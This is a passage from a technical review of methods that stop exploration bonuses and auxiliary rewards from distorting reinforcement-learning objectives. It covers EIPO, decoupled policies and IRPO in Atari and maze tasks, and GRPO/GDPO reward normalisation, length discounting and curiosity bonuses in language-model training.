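Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small navigation task. The agent sees only the 5×5 area around it and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a goal near the top of the map. A corridor along the bottom contains red dots that move to new random places at the start of each episode, so they keep producing an RND bonus. Over five seeds, the agent with the ordinary RND bonus collected less task reward than an agent with no bonus. The EIPO agent collected the most, but only slightly more than the agent with no bonus, which may have failed to find the goal in some runs.

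In EIPO's runs, α fell for roughly the first half-million steps and levelled off as the agent found the goal. After about a million steps, both α and the task return rose. The designers intended this pattern, in which the agent explores first and focuses on the task later.

The experiment doesn't show that the bonus changed the best policy. The agent can stay at the goal and earn 1 per step, so the corridor would be better only if its weighted bonus averaged roughly 1 or more per step, and the researchers don't report the size of the bonus. They describe this kind of distraction as a local maximum, in which the agent follows the easy bonus and never discovers the task reward, which would be a failure of learning.

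The larger trial covered 61 Atari games. All agents used PPO, with at least five seeds per game and about 49 million frames of training, or twice that in *Montezuma's Revenge*. To compare two methods, the researchers took every pair of runs on the same game, one from each method, and calculated how often the first method's run scored higher, counting ties as half. A result of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage.

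RND scored 0.49 against PPO with only the task reward (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), and EIPO scored 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67). The measure shows how consistently a method helps but ignores the size of each win.

The per-game averages show that the RND bonus causes large losses in some games and large gains in others. EIPO also divides the task reward by a running measure of that reward's variability, so the table includes results for RND with only this change added.

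| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, rescaled task reward | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 48,304 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| *Time Pilot* | 19,545 | 9,181 | 21,409 | 21,040 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,799 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,146 |
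| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |

In *James Bond* and *Time Pilot*, rescaling the task reward was enough to recover the score lost to the bonus. In *Elevator Action*, rescaling hardly helped, but EIPO recovered the whole loss. EIPO's own contribution is therefore best judged against the rescaled version of RND. EIPO's mean score was higher than rescaled RND's in 37 of the 61 games, lower in 22 and the same in 2.

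EIPO also preserved task performance fairly well. Its mean score was higher than that of an agent trained only on the task reward in 44 games and lower in 13. The losses were small. In *Amidar*, one of the worst cases, the score was about 14% lower.

Chen and colleagues tested whether EIPO's success could be explained more simply by a better fixed weight for each game. They tried five weights for the RND bonus in each of six games, ranging in *James Bond* from 0.1 to 2,000, and EIPO did better than the tuned agents. No relative weight worked consistently across the games. A bonus about as large as the task reward helped a lot in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*. Although exploration is supposed to be easy in *James Bond*, a large bonus did better there than a very small one.

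Reducing the bonus on a fixed schedule also helped, but EIPO beat that method with a probability of 0.59. In most games α rose during training, consistent with a schedule that reduces the bonus over time. In *Carnival*, however, α fell near the end, and the score jumped at the same time.

### What the trial leaves open

Burda and colleagues gave the original RND agent two value heads. Chen and colleagues don't specify how many the distracted RND baseline agents in this trial had, though they define a value function for the summed reward and list a single discount factor of 0.99. The trial therefore can't show whether separate heads reduce distraction.

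Its agents also trained for far less time than those in the RND paper. The researchers chose the training length so that scores would level off, but with longer training the bonus might still have faded and done less harm.

EIPO's results were less consistent when the added reward was the curiosity bonus ICM. The researchers tested this combination in six games without changing α's starting value or step size. In *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, which produces a large curiosity bonus for failing. EIPO reduced the resulting loss in performance but did not eliminate it. EIPO did poorly in the racing game *Enduro*, which the researchers attribute to its inability to turn the bonus off completely. The bonus's relative weight is its original weight divided by 1 + α, so it never reaches zero.

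### One policy explores and another does the task

A designer can also remove the bonus from the task policy's objective. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021), an exploration policy trains on the task reward plus the bonus and collects all the experience. An exploitation policy learns from the same experience but trains only on the task reward. The exploration policy can explore freely because the designer eventually uses only the exploitation policy.

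Like the exploiting policy in the random coin room, the exploitation policy has no bonus in its objective. The mixed reward can affect it only through the experience it learns from.

However, learning from another policy's experience is difficult. An actor-critic algorithm needs to know how good an action is for the exploitation policy, while the data reflect how often the exploration policy took it. Schäfer and colleagues correct for this by weighting each sample by

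ρ = π_task(a|s) / π_explore(a|s)

If the exploitation policy would take an action 60% of the time and the exploration policy takes it 20% of the time, each sample of that action counts three times. If the probabilities are 90% and 1%, it counts 90 times, and one unusual sample can dominate an update. The weight corrects only for the choice of action in a given state, so if the exploration policy rarely visits the states that matter for the task, the exploitation policy has little to learn from.

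The alternative is to train the exploitation policy with Q-learning, which doesn't need these weights. But Q-learning can still give wrong values to actions that are rare in the data, and the weighted actor-critic version did better in these experiments.

The researchers tested both versions in two simple environments. In DeepSea, an agent descends an N×N grid one row at a time and has to move right at every step to reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. Each move right reduces the reward by 0.01/N, and the action that moves the agent right varies from square to square. An agent choosing at random reaches the goal about once in 1,000 episodes when N is 10 and about once in a billion when N is 30. In Hallway, the goal lies some distance along a corridor that may continue beyond it, which gives a novelty-seeking agent a reason to walk past the goal.

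In several tasks, decoupled agents matched the task returns of ordinary agents with bonuses using less experience. They were also less sensitive to the size of the bonus and how fast it faded, although Schäfer and colleagues call them "only marginally more robust". Training the exploitation policy was unstable in several tasks. The researchers suspect the two policies had become too different for one to learn from the other's experience.

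### Decoupling in the hard Atari games

Chen and colleagues' Atari trial included a decoupled agent with an extra penalty that keeps the exploration policy close to the task policy. This agent appears to do very badly in the games they use to represent hard exploration. They scaled scores so that random play is 0 and PPO with only the task reward is 1. The decoupled agent averaged 1.54, and EIPO averaged 435.56.

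Almost all of this gap comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where PPO without a bonus scored 0.2, the decoupled agent scored zero, and EIPO scored 2,485, roughly 12,000 times the PPO baseline. That ratio alone adds about 414 to EIPO's average over the 30 games in the comparison.

The medians are much closer, at 1.00 for the decoupled agent, 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for ordinary RND. The set of games is also an odd test of hard exploration, because it contains every game in which the researchers judged RND better than PPO alone, including *Breakout* and *Boxing*, where PPO alone scores well. In *Venture*, where PPO alone does poorly, the decoupled agent scored 1,439 and EIPO scored 1,146.

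Decoupling protected task performance in some of the games where the bonus was harmful. In *Elevator Action*, the decoupled agent scored 42,557, close to PPO alone (45,704) and far above RND with the rescaled task reward (12,121). In *James Bond*, it scored 14,996, better than PPO alone.

The extra penalty may explain the failure in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Until the agent finds a reward, the task policy has nothing to learn from, so a penalty that ties the exploration policy to it discourages long, purposeful exploration. EIPO also needs its policies to stay similar, but its second stage moves the task policy towards states that have high value under the mixed policy, so the two can explore together. If the penalty is the cause, the failure isn't evidence against decoupling in general, but the researchers didn't test a decoupled agent without the penalty.

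### Choosing a bonus by its effect on the task

The methods above all start from a given bonus, but in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018), the agent learns the bonus. The algorithm adjusts the intrinsic reward so that the policy trained with it collects more task reward. This lets an agent carry out an older idea, searching for an optimal reward, while it learns. The algorithm improved results in most, but not all, of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks tested, compared with the same learning algorithms using only the task reward.

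Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, keep the intrinsic rewards fixed and adjust the policy that trains on them. Each iteration of their method, intrinsic reward policy optimisation (IRPO), has five steps:

1. Make a copy of a base policy for each of several intrinsic rewards.
2. Update each copy five times using only its own intrinsic reward.
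3. Collect experience with each updated copy, and calculate how changing its parameters would change its task return.
4. Trace this effect back through the five updates, to find how changing the base policy would have changed the copy's task return.
5. Move the base policy in a weighted average of the resulting directions, giving more weight to the copies with higher task returns.

In a simplified version of an example from the paper, a policy has one parameter, θ, with task return −θ² and intrinsic return −(θ + 2)². Task return is highest at θ = 0 and intrinsic return at θ = −2. With a step size of 0.1, each intrinsic update changes θ to 0.8θ − 0.4, so two updates from the task's optimum end at −0.72. IRPO instead moves the base policy to θ = 1.125. Two intrinsic updates from there lead to 0.5 and then to 0, the best policy for the task.

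IRPO still lets the bonus influence the policy, but it chooses a base policy from which updates driven by the bonus lead to good performance on the task. The final policy is an updated copy of that base policy.

Each copy has two critics, one for its intrinsic reward and one for the task. Unlike RND, the algorithm never adds their advantages together. The intrinsic critic guides only the five exploratory updates, and the extrinsic critic guides only the change to the base policy.

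### Nine sparse tasks

Cho and Tran tested IRPO in three grid mazes and six continuous tasks, including moving a robot arm to a target and walking a four-legged robot through a maze. Every task gave a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the walking tasks also penalised falls. Over ten seeds, IRPO had the highest final performance in seven of the nine tasks, and one or two other methods matched it in the remaining two.

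A competing PPO agent with a newer version of the RND bonus learned from the sum of the task reward and the bonus. It barely improved on PPO alone in the grid mazes and in one of the continuous mazes, and it failed completely with the robot arm. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of working out which actions earned which reward.

The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the two agents used different bonuses. IRPO's intrinsic rewards come from a map of how the agent can move through the environment and stay fixed during training, while the RND-style bonus keeps changing. A fairer test would train an ordinary PPO agent on the task reward plus IRPO's fixed rewards.

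A second rival did use the same intrinsic rewards as IRPO, which makes this comparison better evidence for IRPO's method itself. The rival trained a separate skill for each reward, then learned when to use each skill. It needed more experience than IRPO in every task, and it too failed with the robot arm, perhaps because fixed skills don't allow fine enough control. In another test, IRPO also worked fairly well with random intrinsic rewards. These lowered its performance in a grid maze but made little difference in a continuous one, apart from more variation between runs.

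IRPO takes longer to train than PPO, at 2.21 hours instead of 1.62 in one continuous maze (36% more) and 1.12 instead of 0.76 with the robot arm (47% more). It also uses a lot of experience for each update of the base policy. With six intrinsic rewards, one update takes 36 batches, because each copy needs five batches for training and one to measure its task return. The reported learning curves include these samples, and in several tasks the agents without a bonus learned faster at first, even where they ended up with worse policies.

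In the researchers' tests, IRPO's final performance was poor with two exploratory updates, and ten updates needed more experience than five without improving the result. Switching to the ordinary task gradient once the agent had started to find rewards made the results worse and less stable. IRPO can reach the best task policy only if a few intrinsic updates lead there from some base policy, and its task return isn't guaranteed to improve at every step.

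### A different weight for each state

EIPO uses one weight for the whole environment at any given time. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) uses a small network to give each state its own weight, β(s). The network learns weights that make the weighted bonus in a batch correlate with the task reward that follows. Suppose the agent gets equal curiosity bonuses in two rooms, but only visits to the first tend to lead to a reward. The network will raise the weight in the first room and lower it in the second.

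In sparse-reward MiniGrid tasks, PPO agents that used these weights with an ICM bonus learned faster and more steadily than agents that used a fixed weight. But the policy and its single critic still train on the mixed reward, and the design has two weaknesses that matter when the bonus is harmful.

The first is that correlation doesn't depend on scale, so making every weight ten times larger leaves the correlation with the task return unchanged. Training on the correlation can therefore teach the network to move the bonus from one state to another, but doesn't push it to reduce the bonus everywhere. A second term in the network's loss pulls the weights towards a default value, so the designer still has to choose the overall size by hand.

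The other weakness is that the bonus may not fade. The method subtracts the batch average from the prediction errors, divides by their standard deviation and keeps only the positive results. Errors of 1 and 3 give bonuses of 0 and 1. Errors of 0.001 and 0.003 give almost the same bonuses, even though they are a thousand times smaller. This keeps the agent exploring, but it removes the usual reason to expect a curiosity bonus to stop distorting the objective late in training.

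High correlation also doesn't mean that exploring a state caused the later reward. States next to a goal usually have high task returns, so the network may raise the bonus there. In the wandering example, an extra bonus near the goal encourages the agent to delay finishing. If the agent delays long enough, its discounted task return falls and the network may lower the weight again, but nothing ensures that this happens in time.

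### Before the agent has found any task reward

The methods differ most at the start of training in a sparse task, when every return the agent has seen is zero.

| Method | What protects the task | Main cost | With no task reward found yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIPO | A constraint on task return, met only approximately | A second policy and value function | α has no reason to change, and the mixed policy follows the bonus |
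| Decoupled policies | The exploitation policy trains on task reward only | A second policy, which learns from another policy's experience | One policy explores and the other learns nothing |
| IRPO | The base policy follows only the task gradient | Two critics per intrinsic reward and many extra samples | The base policy gets no useful signal |
| Correlation-based weights | No guarantee | A small extra network | Weights move towards their default |

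EIPO, decoupled policies and correlation-based weights all begin much like an ordinary agent with a bonus, so they depend on the bonus to find the first task reward, as does policy-invariant shaping. If the bonus leads the agent to a noisy television instead, these methods have no task return from which to detect the problem.

IRPO can fail when the goal is far away. Each iteration starts again from copies of the base policy, and the base policy can't learn from a task return of zero. If no copy finds the goal within five updates, exploration doesn't build up across iterations the way it does for an agent with a lifelong novelty count. The goals in the trial were evidently close enough to find within five updates.

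Finding a small reward early can also hinder exploration, especially in EIPO, which compares the mixed policy with the best task policy it has so far, not the best possible one. Suppose a coin worth 0.1 lies near the start, a coin worth 1 lies far away, and taking either ends the episode. Once the task policy has learned to take the near coin, a mixed policy that walks past it to explore scores worse on the task. The multiplier α then rises, and the agent may stop exploring before it reaches the far coin.

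## Evidence from training language models on several rewards

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model answers a question, such as a maths problem, and a program gives a reward if the answer is correct. Each token is an action, and the state is the text so far. Developers often add rewards for following a format, being brief or trying unusual answers. Format and brevity rewards differ from a novelty bonus because they follow the developer's rules, but they can also draw the model away from its task.

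### Training without a value estimate

Many developers can't split the value estimate because they use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO turns each answer's total reward R into an advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the answer gets this advantage. The group mean replaces the critic's estimate of expected reward, so value interference can't occur. But an added reward can still change the best policy, and the policy gradients can still conflict.

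GRPO also has to combine the rewards into one advantage, and the order of the steps matters. Suppose a model writes four answers, and each can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format.

| Answer | Correct | Format | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | 1.50 − 0.87 = +0.63 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 + 0.87 = +0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −0.50 − 0.87 = −1.37 |

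If GRPO adds the rewards first, the correct answer gets the same advantage as the two well-formatted wrong ones. Normalising each reward separately gives the correct answer a higher advantage, but only because correctness varies less than format in this group. If two answers had been correct and one well formatted, the well-formatted wrong answer would have had the highest advantage, because separate normalisation doesn't account for which reward matters more.

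Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *GDPO* as group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation. After adding the normalised rewards, GDPO rescales the results across the whole batch, which doesn't change their order. GDPO can still miss differences between answers. If two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, each answer's two normalised rewards cancel. All three advantages are then zero, although Liu and colleagues give this as a case where GDPO produces non-zero advantages.

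### Tests of separate normalisation

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, the smaller model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the larger one averaged 40.9% and 39.2%. GDPO also improved formatting. A version of GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation never learned the format. Some of GDPO's gain may come from reweighting the rewards. GRPO adds them before normalizing, so the correctness reward has more influence because its range is wider.

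They then trained three models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition, with the percentage of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
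| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |

GDPO did better than GRPO, but all three models were less accurate on AIME than before training. On the four other maths benchmarks, accuracy mostly rose or changed little.

A changed objective could explain the drop on AIME. Suppose a short answer is correct with probability q, a long one with probability p, and the brevity reward has weight w. The short answer earns q + w on average and the long one earns p, so the short answer is better whenever

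w > p − q

At w = 1, a long answer can never earn more than a short one, however much it improves accuracy. At w = 0.25, it earns more only if it raises the chance of being correct by over 25 percentage points. This fits the 7B model results of Liu and colleagues, where reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, but reducing it to 0.25 clearly increased the number on AIME. They attribute this to brevity being the easier reward to earn, but the summed reward would favour brevity even if both rewards were equally easy to learn. With GDPO, the exact threshold differs because normalisation changes the weights.

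To fix this, they gave the brevity reward only to correct answers. A short answer now earns q(1 + w), so at w = 1 a long answer earns more if it more than doubles the chance of being correct. With this change, the 7B model's AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. Only the combination of the new reward and separate normalisation beat the model's accuracy before training. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, to 29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO.

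On programming problems with the same kind of brevity reward, GDPO's pass rate on test cases was 1–3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer buggy programs and fewer overlong answers.

### When separate normalisation isn't enough

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared the two orders of adding and normalising in a method that adjusts the reward weights during training. They show that adding first is equivalent to multiplying each normalised reward by

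weight × (standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the sum)

A reward that varies more within the group therefore has more influence than the developer's weight suggests.

Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to be as brief as possible while trying to meet target rates for correct answers, correct format and whole-number answers. If a model missed a target, the weight on that target rose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

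| Method | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weights, add first | 64.0 | 75.1 | 73.1 |
| Adaptive weights, normalise first | 71.2 | 80.2 | 88.7 |
| GDPO | 62.9 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| PPO with adaptive weights | 60.4 | 64.2 | 89.1 |

The first two rows differ only in the order of the steps, so they show a clear benefit from normalising first. GDPO also normalises first, but its 7B model's answers averaged 127 tokens instead of 257, and far fewer were correct. Separate normalisation therefore didn't protect correctness without suitable weights. The PPO version has a learned critic, but it differs from the others in too many ways to tell what the critic contributed.

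*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs, lists four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a baseline with a single combined reward. It attributes the failures to separate normalisation diluting the correctness signal, and recommends making added rewards conditional on correctness, as Liu and colleagues did with their brevity reward. These results are weak evidence against GDPO itself, because one run ran out of memory and another was unstable or crashed.

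### Discounting only the correctness reward

A developer can also encourage brevity without a separate reward for it. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, discount the correctness reward by the number of reasoning tokens, K, but leave the formatting reward undiscounted:

R = γᴷ × correctness reward + formatting reward

They call correctness extrinsic and formatting intrinsic because only correctness defines the task. Length only discounts the correctness reward, so a wrong answer gains nothing from being short.

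Their theory concerns values of γ close to 1. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful answers take L steps on average, its expected correctness reward is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks, so the more accurate policy is better and length matters only between equally accurate policies. The paper proves that, for a finite set of policies and a correctness reward of 0 or 1, there is always a γ below 1 above which the best policies have the highest accuracy and, among those, the shortest successful answers.

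The required γ can be very close to 1. Suppose one policy is correct 90% of the time using 300 reasoning tokens, and another is correct 88% of the time using 200. At γ = 0.9999, the more accurate policy has the higher discounted reward (0.873 against 0.863), but at γ = 0.999, the policy that uses fewer tokens does (0.720 against 0.667).

The same example shows why discounting the formatting reward could be harmful. At γ = 0.9998, the more accurate policy earns slightly more correctness reward, 0.848 against 0.845. If both policies also always earn a formatting reward of 1 and the developer discounts it too, the more accurate policy totals 1.789 and the less accurate one 1.806. The discounted formatting reward would reward the model for shortening even its wrong answers.

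Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, with and without discounting. The first row of the table below shows the same accuracy with 22% fewer tokens.

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
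| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |

These results are averages over three training runs. Two larger models, tested on four harder benchmarks, gave answers 14–43% shorter. Their accuracy rose in six of eight comparisons and fell by about a point or less in the other two.

The researchers chose the value of γ that gave the shortest answers while matching the undiscounted model's training accuracy. The results therefore show that a well-chosen discount can save tokens with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that every discount will. In a separate test, stronger discounting reduced accuracy.

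Counting every token in the response towards the discount, including those for formatting and the final answer, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5–1 percentage point, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or zeros from long numbers. This experiment tests which tokens to count, not whether to discount the formatting reward.

The RND agent needed two value heads to give its rewards different discount factors. GRPO doesn't need them, because it scores finished answers and can discount each reward at its own rate before adding the rewards together. This also avoids the preference reversal that mixed discounts can cause, because the discount is always measured from the start of the answer instead of restarting at each step.

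### Curiosity about answers

*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested two curiosity bonuses for language models. The first bonus rewards answers that are unlikely under the model, measured by the average negative log-probability of their tokens. To stop this bonus from dominating, *CDE* caps it at a fraction of the size of the correctness reward and reduces its weight during training.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the bonus is capped at half the size of the reward. Even with the full bonus, a wrong answer earns only −0.5, which is less than any correct answer earns. But a policy that always gets the full bonus could be up to 25 percentage points less accurate than one that gets none and still earn more on average. The bonus therefore still changes the objective, though the cap limits by how much, so the reduction in weight matters too.

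The experiments support this. A Qwen3 model trained with GRPO averaged 48.2% across four maths benchmarks, both without the bonus and with the bonus at a constant weight. Reducing the weight gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%. Keeping the bonus strong early on and then cutting it abruptly gave the best result, 50.6%.

The second bonus uses a PPO critic with several heads that all predict the correctness reward, rather than each predicting a different reward. Each head learns from a different random sample of the data. The bonus is larger when their predictions differ more, because this suggests that the model has trained on few similar answers. The critic's value estimate is the average of the heads' predictions.

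PPO averaged 46.5% with an ordinary critic, 46.6% with two heads, 48.5% with four and 48.6% with sixteen. Adding heads changes both the bonus and the averaging of value estimates, so part of the gain may come from the averaging.

Dai and colleagues also tried a count bonus, which grouped answers by meaning and rewarded those from rarely seen groups. Most answers fell into the same group or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished different lines of reasoning.

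*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapted RND to language models. Its method, IMAGINE, previously called i-MENTOR, uses a small fixed network and a small predictor that both take the complete question and answer as input. Applying the bonus at every token worked badly because the predictor trained on far more short texts than long ones, since every answer has short beginnings but only long answers have long ones.

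IMAGINE gives a novelty bonus only to wrong answers, reduces it during training and adds it after computing the advantage. If GRPO added the bonus before normalising, a less novel answer could get a negative advantage just because others in its group were more novel. In PPO, adding the bonus afterwards also means the critic never has to predict it, so the bonus can't disturb the task's value estimate and no second value head is needed.

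This protects the value estimate but not necessarily the policy. Suppose one of five answers is correct. GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of about +1.79 and each wrong answer about −0.45. The maximum bonus of 0.5 early in training would raise the advantage of the most novel wrong answer to about +0.05, making that answer slightly more likely instead of less.

IMAGINE still improved accuracy in the main tests, which used Qwen2.5-3B and averaged five runs. With GRPO, it raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.5% on GSM8K and from 38.7% to 47.4% on Countdown-4, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. With PPO, accuracy on Countdown-4 rose from 33.1% to 38.1%. The reported 22% improvement on AIME 2024 is a relative gain from 30% to 36.7%, or only two more correct answers out of 30. Bonuses that were too large, or that faded too slowly or too quickly, reduced the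 benefit.

An ablation on an easier version of the puzzle tested the parts one at a time. GRPO alone scored 67.1%, and adding the novelty bonus raised this to 69.4%. Limiting the bonus to wrong answers gave 70.7%, and adding it after the advantage calculation gave 71.3%. Results varied by about 2 percentage points between runs, so the 0.7-point gain from the last step is little evidence that keeping the bonus out of the normalisation helped.

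### Separate critics for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. Before GRPO became common, *Safe RLHF* (2023) learned a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness, and estimated a separate advantage for each. It maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit.

PPO computes one advantage for the reward, A_R, and another for the cost, A_C, each with generalised advantage estimation and its own value estimates. The policy then follows both, in proportion to

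(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

Here λ is an adjustable weight on harm. It rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, much as EIPO adjusts the weight on the task reward. Suppose a token has a helpfulness advantage of 0.6 and a cost advantage of 0.4. The combined advantage is +0.1 at λ = 1, so training makes the token more likely, but it is −0.15 at λ = 3, so training makes the token less likely.

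Separate estimates suit this method because their targets don't depend on λ, which keeps changing. This is a practical reason to use them, but it doesn't show that they produce a safer or more helpful model than a single critic would.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images and keeps the separate reward and cost advantages. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another successor, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, while SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. Girgis and colleagues' method keeps the adjustable weights but needs no critic.

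### The missing ablation

None of these language-model experiments isolates the effect of having the critic predict the rewards separately rather than together. IMAGINE excludes the bonus from the critic but doesn't compare this with giving the bonus its own value head.

*TPPO* (2026) compares shared and separate heads in a language model's critic, and the version with separate heads was less stable. This doesn't test interference between rewards, because the heads split a single value into its starting level and later changes.

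The closest test of that is still the image-generator experiment in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. Separate value heads raised the score for including the requested objects from 0.42 to 0.50 and raised the other two rewards by smaller absolute amounts.

A direct test would train a language model with PPO on correctness plus a curiosity bonus, varying only whether it has one value head, two value heads or two separate critics. Researchers would also need to measure how accurately each version predicts the correctness reward, because a difference in final accuracy alone wouldn't show that value interference was the cause.

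Another untested option is to use separate policies. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) suggests that language models might benefit from one policy to explore and another to do the task, as in the decoupled agents described earlier.
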